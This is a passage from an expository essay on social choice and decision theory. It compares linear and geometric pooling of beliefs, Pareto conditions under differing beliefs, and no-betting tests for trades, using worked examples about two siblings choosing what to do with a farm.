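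The two reports of 0.8 don't by themselves determine the right answer. If Ann and Bob had read the same survey, it would be 0.8. If they had both started at 0.9, and two independent pieces of bad news had brought each of them down to 0.8, it would be 0.64. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, give the formula for two independent pieces of evidence. Writing odds for the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, the formula is

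combined odds = first party's odds × second party's odds / prior odds

The prior can make a large difference. In their example, 1 per cent of newborns have a genetic trait. Of those who test positive on one test, 70 per cent have the trait, and of those who test positive on another, 20 per cent do. A newborn who tests positive on both has the trait with probability 98.3 per cent. When Piccione and Rubinstein put a version of this question to 93 students, only 3 per cent came close. A fifth of the students averaged the two figures, and others multiplied them or chose the higher one. So the intuitive appeal of averaging is only weak evidence that it is the right method.

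Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend multiplying the parties' probabilities for each state, and then rescaling the results to add up to one, when the parties' evidence doesn't overlap. With an even prior, two reports of 0.8 give 0.94. With other priors, the product needs a correcting factor. But the method gives 0.94 even if the siblings read the same survey, because it counts that survey twice. The merged agent therefore has to know where the parties' beliefs came from, as well as what they are.

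A voting procedure can sometimes combine evidence that the parties never share. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two jurors who must both vote guilty to convict, and who want to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 8/9. Each starts with a probability of 0.1 and privately receives a signal that is wrong one time in ten. One signal of guilt raises the probability to 0.5, and two raise it to 0.9. A juror's vote matters only if the other votes guilty, so a juror who reasons correctly can treat that vote as a second signal. If both follow their signals, they convict 81 per cent of guilty defendants and 1 per cent of innocent ones. Jurors who average the two signals never convict. The siblings could likewise agree to drill only if both vote for it, and then each follow their own survey when voting.

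### Complementary ignorance

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, use private evidence to argue against the restricted Pareto condition. A dealer draws a card from a pack with a single Joker. One player learns that the card is not black, and the other learns that it is not red. Each gives the Joker a probability of 0.04, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. Because they agree on the probabilities, the condition applies, and the merged agent must also bet on an ordinary card. Yet the players' combined evidence shows that the card is the Joker. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*.

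One could reply that Gilboa and colleagues meant their condition only for priors, before anyone has private evidence. Mongin and Pivato answer that this distinction is partly a matter of convention, since a prior in one problem is the result of earlier evidence in another. They prefer to classify beliefs by whether an observer can recover the evidence behind them. This seems right for Ann and Bob, whose opinions about the weather come from decades of experience that neither could list, so no one can return them to a state before they had evidence.

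In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante add that the condition covers different events as agents receive new information. It applied to water when both siblings gave it 0.5, because water was then an agreed event. If Ann's survey arrived first, the condition stopped applying until Bob's arrived, although neither sibling had learned anything about the other's evidence. In the paper's own example, three agents, one of them the planner, first give an event probabilities of 1/6, 1/8 and 1/10. Private information brings all three to 1/4, so they agree that the event is unlikely, but any two of them could prove that it has happened by combining what they know.

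Pivato and Tchouante also point out that a planner can't apply the condition without knowing the parties' probabilities. In a case like the Joker, the planner can infer the answer from these probabilities, because one player gives black cards a probability of zero and the other does the same for red cards. This argument is strong when the evidence is conclusive but weaker for the well, because the planner can't tell from a probability of 0.8 what evidence produced it.

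### Agreement that private evidence can't disturb

Pivato and Tchouante's own Pareto condition, which relies on events such as the late decimal digits of the summer's rainfall, is much less exposed to complementary ignorance. Suppose the rainfall will be somewhere between zero and one metre. Ann thinks low figures more likely and Bob thinks high figures more likely. For a simple case, let Ann's probability density fall in a straight line from 2 at zero to 0 at one metre, and let Bob's rise in the same way. They give these probabilities to an even digit:

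| Digit after the decimal point | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Third | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

The gap shrinks tenfold with each digit. Pivato and Tchouante call a series of events like this *almost-objectively uncertain*, meaning that the probabilities different people give to the events approach the same limit as the series goes on.

Private evidence hardly affects these probabilities. If Ann learns that the rainfall will be less than half a metre, her forecast changes a lot, but her probability that the third digit is even moves only from 0.5005 to 0.5003.

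The condition compares two series of acts whose outcomes depend on such events. A party prefers one series in the long run if, beyond some point, it always prefers that series by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. If every party has this long-run preference, the merged agent must not have the opposite one. As long as there are two lotteries over outcomes that every party ranks the same way, this condition ensures that the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights. It doesn't restrict the merged agent's beliefs, because long-run preferences between these acts provide no information about anyone's beliefs.

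They also prove a simpler theorem, which uses only events to which the merged agent and the parties all assign the same probability. Again, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and its beliefs remain unconstrained. But complementary ignorance can still lead the parties to a misleading agreement about the events' probabilities.

Pivato and Tchouante's separate condition for beliefs doesn't avoid the problem. When the parties maximise expected utility, the condition amounts to requiring the merged agent to follow their unanimous probability judgements, and the urn example shows that it sometimes shouldn't. But Pivato and Tchouante treat beliefs and utilities separately, so a designer can accept their result about utilities and choose the merged agent's beliefs in some other way.

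### Which average survives new evidence

Sharing evidence would deal with the well, the urn and the Joker. It wouldn't necessarily make the siblings agree, because they may have started with different priors. Suppose they have shared everything they know, and Ann gives water a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.5. A new survey, which both can read, then comes out positive. As before, it does so with probability 0.8 if there is water and 0.2 if there isn't. The merged agent can average the siblings' beliefs before the survey and then update, or wait for them to update and average afterwards. With equal weights, the results are:

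| | Average first, then update | Update first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.903 | 0.886 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.923 | 0.923 |

Geometric pooling raises each party's probability for an outcome to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the pooled probabilities add up to one. For a yes-or-no question with two equally weighted parties, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the parties' odds. Ann's odds are 9 and Bob's are 1, so the pooled odds are 3, a probability of 0.75. The survey multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The pooled odds become 12 whether the merged agent averages before the survey (3 × 4) or after it (the square root of 36 × 4). The order makes no difference because the weights add up to one, so the evidence enters the average exactly once.

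If the siblings pool their beliefs linearly first, they get 0.7, and updating raises this to 0.903. If they update first, they reach 0.973 and 0.8, which average 0.886. The well is worth drilling only above 0.9, so they drill only if they pool first. Ann would want to merge before the survey and Bob afterwards. Dietrich and List warn that such differences let someone influence the group by choosing when to disclose information. They call the requirement that the order shouldn't matter *external Bayesianity*.

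The difference comes from the weights. Before the survey, Ann gave a positive result a probability of 0.74, and Bob gave it 0.5. When an agent with the averaged beliefs sees the positive result, Ann's weight in effect rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, because she had thought that result more likely. Someone who averages the siblings' beliefs after the survey with equal weights loses this information. Dietrich notes that making the weights depend on the parties' current beliefs doesn't solve the problem, unless one party gets all the weight. The right weights depend on the probability each party gave the result beforehand, which can't be recovered from their current beliefs.

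A manager that forms a linear average once, and afterwards only updates it, is therefore rational by the usual standard, but its beliefs differ from those of a manager built a week later. This is a defect if the parties expect to repeat the merger or can argue over its date, but it matters much less if they merge only once.

### Dietrich's theorem

Gilboa and colleagues consider one group with fixed beliefs, so their conditions are silent about how the merged agent should change its mind. Dietrich instead considers a rule that produces a merged agent for every combination of beliefs the parties might hold. He imposes three axioms on the rule:

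- *Dynamic rationality.* When every party learns that some event has happened, the merged agent's new preferences are its old ones updated on that event.
- *Minimal Pareto.* If the parties hold the same beliefs about everything, and all of them are indifferent between two acts, the merged agent is indifferent too.
- *Continuity.* Small changes in the parties' preferences make only small changes in the merged agent's.

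He assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, that there are at least three states, and that there is always some state that no party rules out. If the parties' tastes stay fixed, a rule then satisfies the axioms exactly when

u0 = a1 × u1 + … + an × un, up to a constant, and

p0(s) = k × p1(s)^w1 × … × pn(s)^wn for every state s.

The weights w1, …, wn are nonnegative and add up to one, and k rescales the probabilities. So the merged agent pools utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. The weights on utilities can be negative unless we strengthen the Pareto axiom in the usual way. If tastes can change and differ enough, both sets of weights may depend on the tastes but not on the beliefs.

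To see why the average of beliefs must be geometric, suppose everyone learns that the true state is either x or y. Updating preserves the ratio between the probabilities of x and y, both for the parties and for the merged agent. This ratio is all that remains of each party's beliefs, so the merged agent's ratio can depend only on the parties' ratios. If there is a third state, z, then for the parties and the merged agent alike, the ratio of x to z is the ratio of x to y times the ratio of y to z. The function that combines the parties' ratios must therefore turn products into products, and the only continuous functions that do so raise each ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers add up to one because the merged agent must adopt a belief that all the parties share. The argument needs the third state, and Dietrich points out that with only two states linear pooling also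 satisfies the axioms.

The result about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem when the parties hold the same beliefs. It extends to parties with different beliefs because updating never changes the merged agent's tastes, and a chain of updates, some run in reverse, can connect any set of beliefs to any other.

Dietrich's version of the duel shows that the choice of average can change a decision. The first man may be the stronger, the second may be the stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second man gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. The merged agent values a duel at 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, against zero for no duel. It rejects the duel whether it averages their beliefs linearly or geometrically. Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the merged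 agent takes a linear average of the men's updated beliefs, the duel has an expected value of −0.19 and the agent still rejects it. If it instead updates its own earlier linear average, the expected value is 0.08 and it accepts. With geometric averaging, both methods give 0.01, so it accepts either way.

### Evidence among the states

Dietrich extends the theorem to evidence that only one party receives. He requires the merged agent to update as if everyone had received it, and geometric pooling still satisfies the axioms as long as every party's belief has some weight. This is surprising because the geometric average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8, which is the wrong probability in the well example.

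The explanation is that his states have to include the evidence. Ann has seen a positive survey but doesn't know the result of Bob's, and Bob is in the reverse position. Their probabilities in full are:

| State | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Water, both surveys positive | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No water, both surveys positive | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Water, only Ann's survey positive | 0.16 | 0 |
| No water, only Ann's survey positive | 0.16 | 0 |
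| Water, only Bob's survey positive | 0 | 0.16 |
| No water, only Bob's survey positive | 0 | 0.16 |

Geometric pooling gives zero probability to every state that either sibling has ruled out. Only the top two rows remain, in a ratio of 16 to 1, so water gets 0.94. The same calculation gives the right answers for the urn and the Joker. Linear pooling keeps all six rows and still gives water 0.8.

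This is less useful in practice than it looks. Each sibling would have to report beliefs about the other's survey, using states that specify both results, when they could simply show each other the results instead. If they report only the probability of water, geometric pooling does no better than linear pooling.

### The case for linear pooling

The result of geometric pooling depends on how finely we describe the states. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a dry summer a probability of 0.5, and a wet summer brings either early or late floods. Ann gives early floods 0.49 and late floods 0.01, and Bob gives them 0.01 and 0.49. If the merged agent distinguishes only dry from wet, it gives a dry summer 0.5. If it also distinguishes early from late floods, it gives each kind of flood a low probability, because either Ann or Bob thinks it very unlikely. The probability of a dry summer then rises to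 0.78.

This could be sensible if Ann has good evidence against late floods and Bob has good evidence against early ones. If they are only guessing, it is odd that their disagreement about floods makes the merged agent so confident of a dry summer. That confidence also violates the restricted Pareto condition, since both siblings think a bet on a dry summer is no better than a bet on a fair coin. Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule can satisfy both his axioms and that condition unless it copies one party's beliefs.

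Linear pooling gives 0.5 under either description. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, if there are more than two states, linear pooling is the only method that adopts any beliefs all the parties share and makes the merged probability of an event depend only on the parties' probabilities for that event. A merged agent that uses it can therefore settle one question at a time, and nobody can change its probability of snow by adding hail to the list. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities often shift when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, in which case linear pooling is not stable either.

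Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure, but not as a way of reaching well-supported beliefs. One of its faults is that it can link events that everyone considers independent. Suppose Ann gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and a high grain price 0.2, Bob gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and both think the two events are independent. Each therefore gives both events together a probability of 0.16, and so does the linear average. But the average gives each event separately a probability of 0.5, so independence would require 0.25 for both together. A merged agent with these beliefs would lower its probability of a high price from 0.5 to 0.32 on learning that the summer was dry. Geometric pooling preserves independence in this example, but according to Dietrich and List, neither method does so in every case unless it copies one party's beliefs.

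Another way to see this mistake is that a linear average describes an agent who thinks one of the siblings is right about everything but doesn't know which. To that agent, a dry summer is evidence for all of Ann's views, including her view of prices. This assumption is poor when the siblings are good at different things, but it lets the merged agent learn from experience whom to trust, as it did when the survey raised Ann's weight. With geometric pooling, the weights never change, however badly one sibling's forecasts turn out.

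A merged agent could avoid both averages by starting with its own prior and treating the parties' stated beliefs as evidence, like the observer of the urn. It would have to judge how likely each party would be to hold its stated belief in each state, which is usually very hard. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify conditions under which this full calculation gives the same result as geometric pooling. They describe these conditions as restrictive, and one is that everyone starts from the same prior. Ann and Bob would not meet that condition if they still disagreed after sharing all their evidence.

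### When one party assigns probability zero

The two averages differ most when a party rules something out. Suppose Ann gives water a probability of zero and Bob gives it 0.5. Updating can never raise a probability of zero, so no survey will change Ann's mind. Geometric pooling gives the merged agent the same fixed belief if Ann has any weight. This is right if Ann knows that there is no water, as it was for the players who had ruled out the red and black cards. But if she is only stubborn, her zero still prevents the merged agent from ever learning that there is water.

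Linear pooling with equal weights gives water a probability of 0.25, and a positive survey raises this to 0.57. Further positive surveys would bring the merged agent close to certainty, because Ann's weight would shrink towards zero. But if the merged agent averaged the siblings' beliefs afresh after every survey, Ann's probability of zero would always get half the weight, so the average could never go above 0.5.

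If Ann is certain that there is water and Bob is certain that there isn't, geometric pooling gives no answer, because every product of their probabilities is zero. Dietrich excludes this case by assuming that there is at least one state to which everyone gives a positive probability. He defends the assumption by arguing that one of the states is true and no rational party would rule that one out. Dietrich and List exclude zero probabilities altogether when they define geometric pooling.

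Excluding exact zeros does not remove the veto in practice. If Ann gives water a probability of 0.001 and Bob gives it 0.5, then with equal weights geometric pooling yields 0.03, whereas linear pooling yields 0.25. A party that knows the merged agent will use geometric pooling can gain a lot of influence by reporting more certainty than it has.

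## Telling a bet from a mutual gain

Linear and geometric pooling both give Ann and Bob's merged agent a belief. But the siblings may only want to decide whether the merged agent should follow one particular preference they share. Economists have devised several tests for this, mostly for financial regulators, who can see that both sides want a deal but suspect that they are only betting against each other.

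Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two exchanges. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other the reverse, so they trade an apple for a banana. In the second, two people each have a dollar and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the probability is 2/3 and the other 1/3, so they bet their dollars against each other. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, with the two possible outcomes for oil in place of the two fruits. But the bet depends on a difference in beliefs, which can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't. The trade gives both people more of what they like, while the bet only moves a dollar from one to the other.

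### A belief the parties could share

An act f *no-betting Pareto dominates* an act g if every affected party strictly prefers f given its own beliefs, and there is at least one probability distribution that they could all hold and still strictly prefer f. A party is affected if it prefers one act's result to the other's in at least one state.

The oil bet fails this test because one person gains only if a high price is more likely than not, and the other only if it is less likely than not. The duel fails because each man needs a better than 5/6 chance of winning, and they can't both have that. The siblings' agreement on wheat also fails, because Ann prefers wheat to barley only if the probability of a dry summer is above 0.6, and Bob only if it is below 0.5.

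A deal can still pass the test when the parties disagree. Suppose an entrepreneur gives her company a 90 per cent chance of success, which would make it worth $10 million, but won't risk her own $1 million on it. An investor who gives it only a 30 per cent chance puts up the money in return for half the profit. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) calculate in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that the investor expects to gain if the chance of success is above about 18 per cent, and the entrepreneur if it is above zero. Both would therefore expect to gain if they shared any belief above about 18 per cent. The restricted Pareto condition doesn't cover the deal, because the two disagree about how likely its outcomes are.

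To apply the test, an observer has to know the parties' utilities and that they want the deal, but nobody has to report a probability. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can use linear programming to quickly find a suitable belief or establish that none exists.

### What makes a trade a bet

Gilboa and colleagues define a bet for parties who care only about their own wealth and do not enjoy risk. A trade is a bet if everyone involved wants it, it creates no new wealth in any state, and each party's wealth before the trade was the same in every state. The last condition excludes insurance, because someone who buys insurance already faces a risk.

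No bet can pass the test. If the parties shared a belief and all preferred the bet, each must expect to end up with more wealth than they started with, because people who don't enjoy risk won't bet otherwise. But a bet only moves wealth between the parties, so they can't all expect to gain under the same belief.

For acts in general, a supporting belief exists exactly when every weighting of the affected parties' utilities gives a higher weighted sum under f than under g in at least one state. An agreement therefore fails the test exactly when a manager could choose weights that show no gain from it in any state. Equal weights show no gain in any state from either the duel or the siblings' agreement on wheat.

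The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state and an opponent picks a party. The first player receives that party's gain from f in that state. A supporting belief is a probability distribution over states that gives the first player a positive average gain whichever party the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, one exists exactly when the first player can achieve a positive average gain against each known set of weights on the parties. To do that, the first player needs only one state in which the weighted sum of the parties' gains is positive.

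A second theorem gives a reason to be suspicious of a trade that fails the test. If people accept a trade that no shared belief supports, a bookmaker who knows their utilities can design a bet that some of them would accept even if they were fully insured, and can keep a fee. The bookmaker doesn't need to know their beliefs, because their acceptance of the trade reveals enough about how those beliefs differ.

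### A trade that divides the tests

Suppose Ann and Bob consider a joint venture whose result depends on an event H. If H happens, Ann gains 2 and Bob loses 1. If it doesn't, Ann loses 1 and Bob gains 2. Ann gives H a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, so each expects to gain 1.4:

| Probability of H | Ann's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Ann's belief) | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
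| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 (Bob's belief) | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

The venture passes the no-betting test, because any shared probability between 1/3 and 2/3 would make it attractive to both siblings. But it contains a large bet, since it is equivalent to giving each sibling 0.5 for certain and having them bet 1.5 against each other on H. Of the 1.4 that each expects, 0.9 comes from thinking the other is wrong. If they raised the stake a thousandfold, the venture would still pass, because at a shared probability of 0.5 the bet has an expected value of zero, leaving each with the certain 0.5.

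Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires f to be better for every affected party according to every party's beliefs. The venture fails this test because Ann expects Bob to lose 0.4 on average, and Bob expects the same loss for Ann. The idea is that if Ann trusts her own forecast, good faith requires her to advise Bob to stay out.

The entrepreneur's deal with the investor passes this test too. But suppose she had no money at stake and had to work 16 hours a day for three years in return for her half. The investor might be glad to fund her and still think that, with a 30 per cent chance of success, she was making a mistake. The deal would then pass the no-betting test but fail this one.

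*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90 per cent sure he was right and staked $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

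A deal passes the test if the parties' total utility, added up with fixed weights, is at least as high as it would be without the deal under every average of their beliefs, and higher under at least one. The pillow bet fails because it lowers the total by $50 under every belief. The siblings' venture passes with equal weights, because the sum is always 1. It also passes with unequal weights, as long as Ann has between 2/9 and 7/9 of the total weight.

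Brunnermeier and colleagues also offer a version without fixed weights. Under it, an arrangement is inefficient if, for every average of the parties' beliefs, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can vary with the belief. Under Stiglitz's belief, the bet moves $80 from Wilson to him on average, so both would do better if Wilson paid him $80 and they kept the pillow. Under Wilson's belief, both would do better if Stiglitz paid Wilson $80 instead. The bet is therefore inefficient under either man's belief, although neither would have agreed to pay.

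For agreements between two parties, anything that passes the unanimity test also passes the weighted-sum test, since a sum of gains is a gain. Anything that passes the weighted-sum test also passes the no-betting test. To prove this second claim, we can move gradually from Bob's belief, by which he gains, to Ann's, by which she gains. If Bob still gains at Ann's belief, that belief supports the agreement for both. Otherwise his gain falls to zero at some belief in between. The weighted sum is positive there, so Ann must gain, and both gain at a belief slightly nearer to Bob's.

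### A belief that nobody holds

In the siblings' venture, the supporting belief of 0.5 is at least a compromise between their own. The no-betting test doesn't require even that. Gilboa and colleagues describe Amy and Bruce, who both prefer f to g:

| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Amy's gain from f | Bruce's gain from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0 | 1 |
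| 3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | −1 | 0 |

Amy gains if state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce gains if state 2 is more likely than state 1. A supporting belief must therefore make state 2 more likely than state 3, for example by giving states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3. But Amy and Bruce both think state 3 is at least as likely as state 2, so no average of their beliefs supports f.

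Gilboa and colleagues defend the use of beliefs that lie outside the range between Amy's and Bruce's. Amy and Bruce disagree, so at least one of them is wrong, and both might be. If we treat their beliefs as two estimates of an unknown quantity, the true value could easily be higher or lower than both.

This is reasonable for Amy and Bruce, whose probabilities are all close together, but the same permission can make the test worthless. Suppose we add a state to the duel in which both men survive as celebrated heroes. Both give it a probability of zero, so it doesn't affect what either wants. But if both thought it likely enough, both would favor the duel, so the duel now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that the states must be defined carefully, but whoever defines them could then decide which agreements pass the test.

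Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, closes this gap by requiring the supporting belief to match the parties' beliefs on every event to which they assign the same probability. Both duellists assign the heroic state probability zero, so the supporting belief must too, and the duel again fails the test.

Qu's example is a pillow with three possible fillings. Alice and Bob agree that the chance of goose down is 0.1. Alice gives feathers 0.1 and polyester 0.8, and Bob gives them 0.8 and 0.1. They buy the pillow and bet on the filling, Alice on polyester and Bob on feathers. If it is goose down, each gains $30. Otherwise, the one who is wrong loses $100 and the other wins $10. Each expects to gain $1. Under a shared belief, both could expect to gain only if goose down had a probability above 0.6, far higher than the 0.1 they agree on, so the bet passes the no-betting test but fails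 Qu's.

Qu's requirement applies to agreed probabilities but not to agreed comparisons. Amy and Bruce give different probabilities to every event except the certain and impossible ones, so the requirement doesn't restrict the supporting belief, and f passes. Oddly, f fails if they also have a spinner that both consider fair, even though the spinner has no bearing on the choice. Both then give probability 0.4 to the event that either state 2 holds, or state 1 holds and the spinner lands in a marked quarter. The belief that supported f gives this event about 0.46, so the requirement now rules that belief out. By the same reasoning as for the restricted Pareto condition, agreed events of this kind confine the supporting belief to the line through Amy's and Bruce's beliefs, and no belief on that line supports f.

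Without the spinner, and with equal weights in the weighted-sum test, the results are:

| Agreement | No-betting | Qu | Weighted sum | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings' venture | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Amy and Bruce | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Pillow with three fillings | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Duel | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

None of these tests detects agreement that is based on incomplete evidence. Ann and Bob's shared refusal to drill for water passes all four, although their two surveys together supported drilling.

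### Trades in parts and in packages

The result of the no-betting test can also depend on how we divide a deal. The siblings' venture passes as a whole, but if they first collect the certain 0.5 each and then consider the bet of 1.5, the bet fails.

Steps that pass can also add up to a bet. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, one person is certain of the first of two states and the other is certain of the second. The steps bring them these total gains:

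| | First person (state 1, state 2) | Second person (state 1, state 2) | Probabilities of state 1 that support the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 2, −1 | −3, 2 | Between 1/3 and 2/5 |
| After the second step | 4, −4 | −4, 4 | Between 3/5 and 2/3 |

Each step has a belief that supports it, but together the steps amount to a bet of 4, which no belief supports. This can't happen if every step only redistributes a fixed amount of wealth in each state. It also can't happen under the unanimity test, because that test uses the same beliefs at every step.

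Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, turn the problem of packages into a general objection. Their example has four people. Two are risk neutral and have $1 in each state. The other two are risk averse, and each has $2 in one state but only 10 cents in the other. One person of each kind gives state 1 a probability of 2/3, and they trade a dollar in one state for a dollar in the other, which insures the risk-averse person. The other two give state 1 a probability of 1/3 and make the opposite trade. Each trade passes the no-betting test because the two people making it share a belief. The two trades together fail the test because one risk-neutral person gains only if state 1 is more likely than not, and the other gains only if it is less likely than not.

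Crès and Tvede think a regulator should allow trades between people who share a belief, and should also allow combinations of such trades. They also think a regulator who allows two unrelated trades together should allow either alone. But the four people would end up with the same holdings if the risk-neutral pair had bet against each other and the risk-averse pair had insured each other. A regulator who allows the combined trades must therefore allow the bet. Crès and Tvede prove that the only policy that meets all three requirements is to allow every voluntary trade.

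This is a serious objection for a regulator, who has little reason to stop one pair's trade because of what strangers believe. It is less serious for a merged agent that acts for all four people, because the package leaves two of them exactly where a bet would have left them, and the agent may reasonably care about that no matter who traded with whom.

Crès and Tvede also report Darrell Duffie's objection that beliefs and tastes are both parts of a person's preferences, so we have no basis for treating them differently. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people revise their probabilities when they see evidence and argue about them, but rarely argue about whether someone should like apples. They think the case for limiting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. A merged agent is in a similar position. If it declines to place a bet for Ann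 and Bob, they can still bet with each other.

### When the tests give no ranking

A merged agent could use these tests to decide which agreements to follow, but would need something more to choose what to do. The no-betting test doesn't rank staying at home above the duel, because both men prefer the duel. It also doesn't rank two acts when the parties disagree about which is better. Gilboa and colleagues accept this because they designed the test for trades that people arrange for themselves. They contrast such trades with decisions like whether to go to war, which a country must make for everyone at once.

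The weighted-sum test goes further because it can overrule the parties. With equal weights, it ranks staying at home above the duel and barley above wheat. But with three quarters of the weight on Ann, wheat is better under her forecast and barley is better under Bob's, so the test ranks neither crop above the other. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) attributes this incompleteness to the requirement that one policy be better under every belief the planner finds plausible.

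Brunnermeier and colleagues give a case in which Wilson is 90 per cent sure that the pillow is poisonous and removing it would be worth $100 to the public. The bet's total value is positive under Wilson's belief and negative under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in the market in such cases. A farm manager can't follow that advice, because leaving the field empty is also a choice, and both siblings may think it worse than either crop.

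## A merged agent with a set of beliefs instead of one

The weighted-sum test ranks one act above another only if the first is better under every belief in a range. Ann and Bob could build a manager who always uses this test instead of settling on one probability. Mongin's theorem doesn't cover such a manager, because it assumes the merged agent maximises expected utility with a single prior.

An agent can use a set of probabilities in two main ways. An agent with *Bewley preferences*, named after the economist Truman Bewley, considers one act at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. If one act has higher expected utility under some probabilities and lower under others, the agent does not rank them, which is different from being indifferent. An agent with *maxmin preferences* values each act at its lowest expected utility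 under any probability in the set and chooses the act with the highest value.

Suppose the manager gives Ann three quarters of the weight and accepts every probability of a dry summer from Bob's 0.4 to Ann's 0.7. Wheat is then worth between 0.45 and 0.60, and barley is worth 0.575. A Bewley manager can't rank the crops. A maxmin manager compares wheat's lowest value, 0.45, with barley's 0.575 and plants barley.

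### Vague managers and vague parties

Giving only the manager a set of beliefs doesn't help. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) proved that if each party has a single probability and their tastes differ enough, a Bewley manager who follows all their shared preferences must have a single probability too. The manager is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and has to copy one party's preferences.

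The two plans for the birds show why. Both siblings are indifferent between a plan in which the birds thrive if the summer is wet and one in which they thrive with a known chance of 0.6. The manager must therefore rate the two plans equally under every probability it accepts. If Bob has any weight, the only probability of a dry summer it can accept is his 0.4. In the same way, plans for the harvest rule out every probability except Ann's 0.7.

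The result changes if each party also has a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose that the parties all have Bewley preferences and that their tastes again differ enough. Danan and colleagues proved that the merged agent then follows every shared preference exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights, and every probability in its set is also in the set of each party with a positive weight.

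Say Ann accepts any probability of a dry summer from 0.5 to 0.8, and Bob any from 0.4 to 0.6. If both have some weight, the manager can use only probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose it also accepted 0.7. Bob thinks the chance of a wet summer is at least 0.4, so he finds the plan in which the birds thrive in a wet summer at least as good as a known 0.4 chance that they thrive. Ann is indifferent between the two. But at 0.7, the manager gives a wet summer a probability of only 0.3, so it can't share Bob's preference.

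The manager's beliefs are less vague than either sibling's. It can even settle on 0.55 alone and maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. The siblings' vagueness removes the impossibility here, and the merged agent can be as definite as we like. Spurious unanimity causes no trouble either, because if each sibling prefers an act under every probability they accept, they both prefer it at 0.55. With these ranges, neither sibling has a definite preference between wheat and barley, so a manager who plants barley overrides neither of them.

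Now let Ann's range be 0.7 to 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 to 0.3. Both definitely prefer wheat, for opposite reasons, but their ranges don't overlap, so either Ann or Bob must get zero weight. Nakamura notes that research on markets found the same dividing line. If a group as a whole faces no risk, its members have no reason to bet against each other if and only if they all find some probability plausible. With the first pair of ranges, no bet on the weather would definitely appeal to both siblings, whatever the odds, but with the second pair, both would accept an even bet.

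Using the overlap makes sense if each party's range reflects what its evidence has ruled out. Danan and colleagues suggest that compatible beliefs can arise from separate but consistent pieces of evidence, or from a shared model that nobody fully trusts. But the rule gives more influence to a party that is precise without justification. If Ann claimed to be sure the probability was exactly 0.6, the manager would have to adopt 0.6, even though Bob had been open-minded.

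### Following agreement only where tastes agree

When the parties' ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to *common-taste* acts. Two acts qualify if the parties' utilities over all the acts' possible outcomes are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, two plans qualify if each would bring either a good harvest with thriving birds or a failed harvest with no birds. Wheat and barley don't qualify, because Ann judges them by the harvest and Bob by the birds.

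Under this weaker principle, the merged agent's utility is again a weighted sum, and each probability distribution in its set must be a weighted average of distributions that the parties accept. If the siblings' ranges are 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3, the manager can use any probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.5, which neither sibling finds plausible. Danan and colleagues give an example about European climate policy, in which the French government puts the chance of four degrees of warming at 10 to 50 per cent and the British government puts it at 40 to 60. The full principle limits the European Commission to between 40 and 50 per cent, while the weaker one allows anything from 10 to 60.

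This is only an outer limit. The manager may accept the whole range, part of it or a single probability, so it no longer needs a set of beliefs. The limit also doesn't solve the problem of siblings with different expertise. If each sibling has definite beliefs, every belief the manager may hold still lies on the line between theirs, so the manager can't combine Ann's forecast of the weather with Bob's forecast of the grain price.

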